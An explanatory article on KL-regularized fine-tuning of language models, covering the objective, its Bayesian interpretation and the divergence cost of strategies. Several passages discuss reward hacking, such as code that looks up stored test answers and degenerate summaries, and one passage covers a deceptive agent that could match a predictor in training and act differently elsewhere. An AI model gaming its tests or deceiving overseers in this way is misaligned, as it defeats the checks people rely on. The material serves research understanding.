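# KL-regularized fine-tuning and the cost of a strategy as divergence from the base model

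## Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the base model

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model to earn a reward while penalizing it for behaving differently from the model it started as. The reward is a score for each response, from either a model of human preferences or a program that checks answers. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and it remains the textbook form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method's main consequence is that the less probable a behaviour is under the starting model, the more reward it must earn to be worth learning.

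### A language model as a distribution over responses

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response gives the probability of that response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens. For any prompt, the model is a probability distribution over responses, and running the model means sampling a response from that distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats models as distributions over full sequences, and most of the theory doesn't require considering individual tokens.

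In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy, π, is the model being trained. The base model, π0 ("pi-nought"), is the frozen model from which the penalty measures π's drift. In practice, π0 has usually had some fine-tuning already, although "base model" often means a model fresh from pretraining on internet text in other contexts.

### From demonstrations to a reward

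A freshly pretrained model continues text and usually does not answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, followed by a long run of unrelated web text. The standard fix is the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

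They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these by ordinary supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine responses, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). It is trained so that the difference between two responses' scores equals the log odds that a contractor prefers the first. Contractors should therefore prefer a response that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88% of the time.

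The last step is reinforcement learning. The demonstration-trained model writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, this time with no human labels, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then shifts probability toward the responses that scored well. To limit over-optimization of the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at each token for diverging from the demonstration-trained model. Labelers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

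A newer variant replaces the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer against the known one, or runs a test suite on code, and returns pass or fail. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024. The training loop is otherwise the same, though many recent recipes omit the KL penalty.

### KL divergence and its direction

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the base model is

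KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y | x) · ln[ π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ],

where the sum runs over all responses. In words: draw responses from the policy, note for each one the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the policy than under the base model, and take the average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a base model, asked for a summary, can give only two responses: a plain one with probability 0.99 and a rhyming one with probability 0.01. Training moves the policy to an even split. Then

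KL(π ‖ π0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats.

Exchanging the two distributions gives a different number, 0.64 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. At the extremes the two directions part company altogether:

| How often the policy rhymes | KL(π ‖ π0) | KL(π0 ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.01 | infinite |
| Half the time | 1.61 | 0.64 |
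| Always | 4.61 | infinite |

The penalty in fine-tuning uses the middle column. It averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often does what the base model rarely does. Dropping a rare behaviour adds almost nothing to the penalty. The divergence in the right-hand column averages over the base model's responses and grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of them approaches zero. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with his book, calls the middle column reverse KL and the right-hand column forward KL. He points out that supervised training minimizes forward KL, with the training data in place of π0. A model that learns from demonstrations must therefore give some probability to all of them, whereas a policy under the KL penalty may settle on a few responses, as long as the base model gave those a decent probability.

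### The objective

Training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

Training tries to increase J(π), which equals the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from π₀. The expectation E averages the reward r over prompts x from the training set and responses y drawn from π, and the divergence is averaged over the same prompts. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward needed to justify one nat of divergence.

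Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, scaled their reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. They set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles, so the penalty for ten nats of divergence cancelled a reward gain of one standard deviation. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03, at which it took about 33 nats to cancel the same gain.

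An equivalent form subtracts a penalty from each response's reward, giving the response a score of r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y | x) / π0(y | x)]. If training has made a response 100 times more likely than it was under the base model, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.46 points. The objective has a single best policy, the base model with its responses reweighted according to their reward. Real training only approximates this policy.

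### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, borrowed it from a branch of control theory and applied it to small recurrent networks that generated melodies or molecules written as strings of characters. They froze a copy of the trained network, then rewarded a second copy for obeying rules of music theory while penalizing its divergence from the first. (They divide the reward by a constant c where later papers multiply the penalty by β, which is equivalent.) The rules only partly described good melodies, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs and to stay varied. Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a pretrained GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons. They expected it to keep the output varied, coherent and on topic, and to keep the policy from moving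 too far from the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model's scores may be unreliable on text unlike the text it was trained on.

The negative KL divergence is the entropy of the policy plus the average of ln π0 over the policy's responses. The entropy measures how spread out the responses are, so rewarding it keeps them varied. The average is high when the base model would plausibly have written the responses, so rewarding it keeps them coherent. Both terms are needed. Jaques and colleagues note that with only the second, the best policy is deterministic. In a task that rewarded positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues got "easily easily easily!" with no bonus or penalty, and strings such as "Liam Liam! Love this ride instantly" with only an entropy bonus.

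The two kinds of reason for the penalty also differ in how much they depend on a faulty reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing reward alone would collapse the model onto its single highest-scoring response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the penalty would still be useful for preventing that collapse. Keeping the policy where the reward model works matters only because reward models are flawed, and this second use, as a defence against bad rewards, is the one open to doubt.

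Staying close to the base model can keep text readable without making it good, as an accident at OpenAI showed. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty in such a way that the model was still pulled toward natural language. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward flipped, the model learned overnight to write nothing else, whatever the prompt.

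### Proxy reward and true utility

Training maximizes a proxy reward r, which is useful only so far as it tracks the true utility V that the designers want. A model can earn more r by delivering more V, which is honest improvement, or it can earn r without delivering the V that r is meant to indicate, which is gaming, or reward hacking.

Optimizing a reward model produced real gains and possibly some gaming in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a project on summarizing Reddit posts. Here V is how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary, and r is the score from a reward model trained on labelers' comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy optimized for r to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. But the policies had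 also learned to write longer summaries, and for a larger policy, length explained about a third of the advantage over supervised training. Whether that third counts as gaming depends on how much one values brevity.

When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a summarization model more strongly against an earlier reward model, labelers liked the summaries better at first, then worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The summaries of a post about a broken fridge and a post about a secretive girlfriend followed the same misspelled template, full of triple question marks and ending in "pls halp" or something close to it. The summaries still roughly conveyed each post's gist.

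Labelers can reward behavior that researchers don't want. The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones of Reddit posts 96% of the time. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the instructions never forbade it. But the researchers had wanted real summaries, and they suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick.

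Suppose a model earns one point on a coding task if its function passes every test in a suite. It can improve honestly, by writing a function that computes the right answer for any input, or game the tests, by writing one that looks up the test inputs in a table of stored answers. Both functions earn the point, but the lookup function is useless in practice because it can't handle inputs the tests leave out.

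The formula for KL(π ‖ π0) contains neither r nor V, so the penalty cannot target gaming as such. It only penalizes behavior that is rare in the base model, which sometimes includes gaming. The policy that produced the "pls halp" summaries had drifted 250 nats from its starting point, or about five nats per token for a summary limited to 48 tokens. By contrast, Ziegler and colleagues' policy produced cheerful story continuations of up to 24 tokens with a total divergence of 10 nats.

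The molecule experiment by Jaques and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their network learned to exploit the reward with a bare chain of carbon atoms, so they had to patch the reward by hand. Even with the patch and the penalty, it drifted toward simplistic, carbon-heavy molecules that met most of the targets while an estimate of their drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Part of their explanation is that carbon was already highly likely under the pretrained network, so the shortcut incurred little penalty. On a hard programming problem, the base model might similarly be more likely to write a table of stored answers than a correct solution. The penalty could then discourage doing the task better more than it discourages gaming the reward.

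## The best policy as a Bayesian update of the base model

Maximizing reward alone puts all of the policy's probability on the top-scoring response, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward, however narrow the gap. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point to symptoms, such as repetitive or less fluent text, in earlier work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. More exploration wouldn't prevent the collapse, because the optimum would be the same even if training tried every possible response equally often.

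When several responses tie for the top reward, a policy has the same expected reward whether it produces one of them or all of them. In practice, policies often end up producing only a few, a pattern that *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in several areas of reinforcement learning.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even to someone who wants only one good summary, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because methods that sample many answers and compare them often beat taking the single most likely one. They accept that there is a case for allowing collapse in tasks like translation.

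### Deriving the best policy

With the penalty, the optimum is a reweighted copy of the base model. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, here in the order that Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, give it. Fix a prompt, drop it from the notation, and write out the objective:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π0(y) ]

Take β outside the sum:

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · { r(y)/β − ln[ π(y) / π0(y) ] }

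Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms in braces merge:

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · ln[ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

The numerator, π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum over all responses Z, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The numerator is then Z · π*(y). Putting that back, and using the fact that π sums to one, gives

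J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on π. Training can therefore change only the last term, which measures divergence from π* rather than from the base model. That term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). This requires only that Z be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees.

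Suppose the base model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each by its base probability gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.07, which sum to Z = 1.56, and dividing by Z gives the best policy. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from base, in nats |
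|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 4.59 |

C has the highest reward but remains rare under π* at β = 1. A policy that always gave C would earn a reward of 2 and incur a KL penalty of ln 100, or 4.61, for a total score of −2.61. The base model, which incurs no penalty, scores 0.31, and π* scores 0.45. At β = 0.25, always giving C scores 0.85, close to the best possible score of 0.96.

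Z drops out when two responses are compared:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π0(a) / π0(b) ] · exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β )

Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and equally rewarded responses keep their base-model odds.

### Where Bayes' rule comes in

Bayes' rule has the same form as the last equation. It multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods to get the posterior odds, where a hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Here the hypotheses are responses, the prior is the base model, and exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

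To make this exact, Korbak and colleagues introduce an event, "optimality", whose probability given response y is exp(r(y)). They set β to 1 and require rewards of zero or below so that exp(r(y)) is a valid probability. Conditioning the base model on the event then gives π*. For instance, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, π* is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the same construction with the log-probability of positive feedback as the reward.

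Computing π* directly requires summing over every possible response to find Z. Variational inference, a standard way to avoid such sums, searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. KL-regularized fine-tuning does this by searching the distributions that the network's possible settings can produce. At β = 1, J(π) is what statisticians call an "evidence lower bound". It never exceeds ln Z, the log-probability of the optimality event, and equals ln Z only when π is the posterior.

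Korbak and colleagues think that the Bayesian description explains more than the reinforcement-learning one. They argue that reward maximization degenerates without the divergence term, while methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for the success. Their view also separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method to approximate it, which distinguishes failures caused by a wrong target from failures of training to reach it.

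It should be possible to sample from the target policy π* without training the model. Hwang and colleagues do roughly this for agents built on models whose weights they can't access. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, use a small trained network to predict which will earn high rewards, and periodically drop weak attempts and duplicate strong ones. With enough attempts and an accurate predictor, the samples approach π*. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting and, given enough computation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In practice they may keep only the best attempt, which helps performance but means the result is no longer a sample from the posterior.

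### Soft and hard conditioning

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, so π* approaches the base model. As β shrinks toward 0, π* concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. If there is only one such response, as in the table, π* collapses onto it, just as it would if we maximized reward alone.

A pass-or-fail reward has a more interesting limit, because many responses can share the top score. If the base model passes with probability p, the best policy passes with probability

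p · exp(1/β) / [ p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p ].

If the base model passes 1% of the time, the best policy passes 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.25 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. The passing responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another. As β approaches 0, the probability of failure goes to 0, leaving the base model conditioned on passing. Sampling from the base model and discarding every failure gives the same distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all policies that always pass, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

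When β is exactly zero, every policy that always passes scores 1, including one that repeats a single passing answer forever, so the objective doesn't favor the filtered model over the others. Even a tiny penalty breaks this tie. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate instead of β, because a pass rate is easier to interpret. For example, taking a base model from 1% to 90% requires a β of about 0.15. The same β will give different pass rates on prompts of different difficulty.

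Conditioning on passing is hard conditioning. It removes every response that fails and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. A rule that a chatbot must never curse is an example. Reweighting by exp(r/β) at a positive β is soft conditioning. It never fully eliminates a response, and when rewards have many levels, it keeps favoring higher scores, however high they are. A filter that keeps every summary scoring above 8 treats an 8.1 and a 50 alike, whereas soft conditioning at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the 50 relative to the 8.1 by about 10¹⁸.

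### Is the reward a log-likelihood?

Any reward with an upper limit can formally be treated as a log-likelihood once divided by β. Subtracting the maximum from every reward leaves π* unchanged and makes exp(r/β) a number between 0 and 1. This number can be called a probability, but it may not be the probability of anything that happened.

Reward models trained on comparisons come fairly close to supplying the evidence a Bayesian update needs, because differences between their scores are the log odds of a labeler's preference. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds between two responses by the labeler's odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the labeler's odds, as if there were ten independent, equally strong pieces of evidence. A one-point lead in score, which corresponds to a 73% preference, then multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bayes' rule does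 not justify counting the same judgment ten times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. This is a large gap because β determines how far the evidence moves the model.

A faulty likelihood also produces a faulty posterior. If labelers reward confident errors, the update will favor them, and Bayes' rule does not correct this.

### Is the base model a prior worth keeping?

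A Bayesian prior normally expresses how plausible each hypothesis is. The base model's probabilities express how often a text would occur, not how likely it is to be good, so common misconceptions get more probability than correct solutions to hard problems.

In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) nevertheless defends the human prior as a safety constraint. He argues that designers can never be sure they have the right reward, and that human text carries a lot of information about what people value. Staying near that text might keep a model's reasoning understandable and stop it from acting in ways no human would think of. He grants that if designers could be sure of the reward, they might do better to leave human text and its biases behind. He also describes alignment as a series of updates in which the posterior from one stage is the prior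 for the next, which fits the usual practice of starting from a model already trained on demonstrations.

The opposing view is that closeness to existing text is a stand-in for things designers could ask for directly. Someone who wants ten varied drafts can reward variety, and someone who wants the best action has no use for a random one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a KL term, and that the term preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Using the term can improve generalization with a capable base model as the prior, but it can hold back learning if that model is weak.

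### Does training reach the optimum?

The derivation compares all possible distributions, but training searches only those a network can represent, and it moves in small steps. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on pass-or-fail rewards raised the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts, sometimes below the base model's. π* can't do worse than the base model in this way, because it passes each problem at least as often. Some of these runs may have had no KL penalty, so π* wasn't their target. Where there was a penalty, training missed the optimum, perhaps because a network that can't represent π* scores better by concentrating on a few passing answers.

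Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the divergence, since a policy can minimize KL(π ‖ π*) fairly well while putting little probability on parts of its target. They trained toward the filtered model with other divergences, and their method solved a wider range of problems on a theorem-proving benchmark than earlier methods did.

Korbak and colleagues name one regularity that their account doesn't explain. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. The paper's partial explanation is that a small move away from the base model changes the reward in proportion to the size of the move, but changes the divergence in proportion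 to its square, because the divergence is at its minimum at the base model.

The formula for π* gives the same relation over a longer range if the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best policy then gains σ²/β in reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL) for every β. This doesn't explain why policies partway through training, which need not be optimal for any β, follow the same curve. The straight line is not an upper limit on reward in general, though the 2022 paper suggests it might be. In the example with A, B and C, the best policy at β = 0.25 gains 1.32 points, while the line gives 1.12.

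### Conditioning on a flawed proxy

If the proxy reward is wrong in places, is a model conditioned on a high score any safer than one optimized for it? Forum users discussed this question after Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback was worse than prompting or filtering.

A commenter, davidad, argued that human raters prefer answers that look well reasoned, including invented ones, to "I don't know". In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and consistent with other sources. He argued that filtering a model's outputs preserves this correlation, while reinforcement learning pressures the model to break it. Buck replied that with a KL penalty, the trained model is just the base model with more probability on the responses the overseer prefers. He said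 this shouldn't generally be worse than best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. davidad felt only slightly better about the method after learning that InstructGPT had used such a penalty.

Sam Marks then gave an example, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which filtering does better than reinforcement learning. A model blends three components: one optimizes for both truth and persuasiveness, one for truth alone, and one for persuasiveness alone. Raters can measure only persuasiveness. Selecting the blended model's most persuasive outputs also raises their average truth score, because the component that optimizes for both contributes to both scores. Reinforcement learning that adjusts the blend instead gives all the weight to whichever component is most persuasive. If that is the component that optimizes for persuasiveness alone, the truth score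 drops to zero.

The example has no KL penalty, but Marks thought a small one would change little, because his model can't represent the reweighted distribution π*. Paul Christiano agreed that, with a penalty, the mismatch could arise only if the model couldn't represent π*. Marks doubted that the example captured much of the reward hacking seen in practice, since reward hacking also occurs with best-of-n. Erik Jenner suspected that filtering might look safer only because people seldom filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model's scores.

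Even at the exact optimum, soft conditioning is vulnerable to a single output with an extremely high reward. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Suppose all the sentences are equally likely at first. If we keep only those scoring above 99, the adversarial sentence appears about once in 10,000 draws. Under soft conditioning, it gets more than half the probability unless β exceeds about 7,200. At that β, the penalty is so strong that the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst.

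Buck later narrowed his claim, saying that which method is worse at a given reward depends on how the overseer's score and true utility vary together. The formula for π* supports this. Among responses with the same score, the filter and the optimal policy both keep the base model's mix of good and bad, so they differ only in which scores they favor. Filtering is safer when the highest scores are mostly errors and the filter's threshold lies below them. Otherwise it has no general advantage in theory, and davidad's worry applies to training that does not reach π*.

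### Fine-tuned models as predictors

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) rely more on the Bayesian result in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They hope to use language models safely as predictors of the world, for example by having one predict what a careful human researcher would write. A prompt conditions the model on particular text, while fine-tuning could condition it on something less direct, such as "some text that meets these criteria". Their plan depends on what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning on human feedback yields a predictive model with a condition applied rather than an agent pursuing reward. They consider this plausible but uncertain.

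Hubinger and colleagues write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. But the theorem describes the probabilities of responses, and a predictor and a deceptive agent could give the same responses on every training prompt and then act differently elsewhere. In his thesis, Korbak distinguishes the claim that the method conditions the base model "in the limit" from the hypothesis, which concerns what real training produces. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis could fail if a model starts by predicting a helpful agent, because training might then remove everything except the agent's machinery for pursuing goals. They also count mode collapse as evidence against the hypothesis, since fine-tuned models get stuck on one successful policy, whereas the theory implies that they should keep the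 alternatives.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be unclear what condition a reward represents. A reward of 1 for a cat in the picture and 0 otherwise clearly represents "there is a cat", but a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property and using its logarithm as the reward, which gives the likelihood a definite meaning. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least using a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the update can raise the odds of one response over another by a factor of at most about 22,000, so a response that starts out a billion times less likely than another remains much less likely.

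## The price of a strategy, measured by its improbability

The formula for the best policy gives the probability of each response, but reward usually goes to whole families of responses, such as all the programs that look up stored answers. A strategy, S, is such a family, and its base rate, p, is the total probability that the base model gives it on a given prompt. The price of the strategy is the smallest KL divergence from the base model that lets a policy follow it with a stated probability, a.

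### The least divergence that will do

Divide all responses into those in S and the rest. Inside S, the policy's probability for a response is a times its probability among the responses in S, and the base model's is p times the corresponding figure. The log ratio therefore splits into ln(a/p) and a part that depends only on how each model divides its probability within S. Doing the same for the rest and averaging gives

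KL(π ‖ π0) = a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln[ (1 − a)/(1 − p) ] + a · K₁ + (1 − a) · K₂,

where K₁ is the divergence between the two models restricted to S, and K₂ is the divergence between them restricted to everything else. Neither can be negative. Both are zero if the policy keeps the base model's relative odds within each group, so the price is

a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln[ (1 − a)/(1 − p) ].

If the policy always follows the strategy, a is 1 and the price is ln(1/p). *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives this for the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives a more general result that covers every a. The best policies for a pass-or-fail reward, described in the previous section, therefore have the smallest divergence from the base model of any policies with the same pass rates.

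The table gives prices in nats.

| Base rate | Followed 1% of the time | 10% | 50% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

Making a strategy 100 times rarer under the base model adds only 4.6 nats to the KL divergence needed to always follow it. Occasional use requires little divergence even for very rare strategies. For example, a policy can follow a one-in-a-million strategy one time in a hundred, 10,000 times as often as the base model does, with a divergence of about 0.08 nats. If the policy follows a strategy with probability a and the base model follows it with probability p, the divergence needed is roughly a · ln(a/p) when a is small but still far above p. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this approximation for a policy that sometimes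 produces one particular output. In the example above, it gives 0.09 nats.

To convert nats into reward, suppose every response in S scores Δ points higher than every response outside it. The best policy multiplies the base model's odds of S by exp(Δ/β), so it follows the strategy half the time when Δ = β · ln[(1 − p)/p]. With β = 0.1, a strategy with p = 10⁻⁶ needs a lead of 1.38 points to be followed half the time. The switch is fairly abrupt, since the best policy follows the strategy about 10% of the time at 1.16 points and about 90% at 1.60.

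### Why the unit is the strategy

Almost any specific long text is extremely improbable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and represents how many plausible next tokens a model effectively chooses among at each step. On a story-writing task, one model had a branching factor of 4.05 before fine-tuning, or about 1.4 nats per token. At that rate, a typical 1,000-token story has a probability of about e^−1400, and a policy that always reproduced that story would diverge from the base model by about 1,400 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations cut the branching factor to 2.35, but a policy that always reproduced one typical 1,000-token story would still diverge from the fine-tuned model by about 850 nats.

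A strategy can be fairly probable under the base model even if each text in it is nearly impossible, because it contains so many texts. The model is very unlikely to write any particular story, for example, but it writes some story whenever it is asked for one. If a dog narrates one in 22,000 of the base model's stories, a policy can always write dog-narrated stories with a KL divergence of about ten nats, provided that it varies them as the base model would.

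Programs that game a test suite by looking up stored answers may also differ in their variable names, comments and layout, and all of them pass. The KL divergence needed to adopt this strategy depends on their combined probability under the base model, so it is lower than the divergence needed to always produce any one of them. When only one strange string earns the reward, there are no variants to add to its probability. Kwa and colleagues put the divergence needed to always produce one string, which they had found by searching for high scores, at about 1,340 nats.

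A strategy's improbability under the base model sets the minimum divergence, and a real policy may exceed it. If training collapses a policy onto one lookup program, K₁ is no longer zero, and the divergence depends on how improbable that exact text is. This collapse raises the divergence of gaming above what its base rate suggests, but it does the same for honest work.

The boundary of a strategy is partly a matter of judgment. "Lookup tables written as Python dictionaries" is a smaller set than "lookup tables" and so has a higher price. If all lookup tables receive the same reward, the larger set is the relevant one, and using the smaller one overstates the price.

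In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) could measure how often models give instructions for making dangerous substances in two ways. They could compute the probability of one specific sentence in a single pass through the model, but this might not reflect the chance of useful instructions in any wording. Sampling many answers and counting the useful ones came closer to measuring that chance, but took far more computation.

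### Paying once at the start

A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the policy and the base model is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π0) = E[ KL₁ + KL₂ + KL₃ + … ].

Each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, given the text so far. When the policy and the base model would continue a text the same way, the remaining terms are zero, no matter how long the text is or how odd it looks.

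Suppose a policy always opens with a choice that the base model makes once in 10,000 times, then continues exactly as the base model would after that opening. Its divergence from the base model is 9.2 nats, all from the first step. Now suppose another policy improves its prose slightly throughout, diverging by 0.05 nats per token, roughly the effect of doubling a word's probability from 10% to 20%. Over 500 tokens this adds up to 25 nats, as much as always following a strategy that the base model follows once in 72 billion times. The slight changes in prose therefore produce a much larger total divergence than the unusual opening.

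Per-token averages can obscure how far a policy has moved from the base model. The policy with the unusual opening averages 0.018 nats per token over 500 tokens. If the response doubles in length, that average halves, although the policy's behavior is no closer to the base model's. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that used much of its allowed divergence early, to switch to a simple pattern of saying nothing. They advise practitioners to consider total divergence rather than the per-token average.

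The first few words of an answer strongly affect the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave a set of harmful requests to Llama-2-7B without safety training, and it answered 69% of them harmfully. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. The model could already continue a refusal without safety training, but it usually didn't start one.

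Qi and colleagues also compared models before and after safety training and found that the per-token KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. This is consistent with a model entering a strategy at the start of its response. But they measured the divergence along harmful answers written in advance, whereas the penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so their result does not directly show how the penalized divergence was distributed across tokens.

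Yang and colleagues got a similar result without focusing on safety. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no fine-tuning to write most of each answer, and a smaller fine-tuned model to supply a single word whenever the large model's predictions were uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly uses openings such as "Sure" to steer a model toward narrow paths it already had.

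### Honest strategies can be cheap to enter

None of this favors gaming as such, because a single phrase can also start a model checking its work. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) gives "Let's verify this result by..." as an example of verification and lists similar phrases for abandoning a failed approach. If the base model often follows such a phrase with a competent check, training only has to make the phrase more common.

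The phrase that opens a check isn't enough, because the check must also find and fix the error. If the base model begins a check in one of every 50 solutions, and half of these checks succeed, then a successful check has a base rate of 1 in 100 and a price of 4.6 nats. Beginning the check accounts for 3.9 nats and its success for the other 0.7. If the base model instead began checks often but performed them badly, most of the price would come from the success of the check.

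Base models differ in how readily they verify their work and backtrack. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called Countdown. It reports that Qwen already did both before reinforcement learning, while Llama did not, and links this difference to why some models keep improving under such training while others stall. After Llama had first learned from examples of the missing behaviors, reinforcement learning made them more frequent. By raising the base rate of an honest strategy, the examples reduced the divergence needed to adopt it.

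Some genuine improvements require many choices. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared 32-billion-parameter models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Next-token probabilities were nearly unchanged at 83% to 98% of token positions, depending on the training method. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, but individual responses had large changes scattered throughout.

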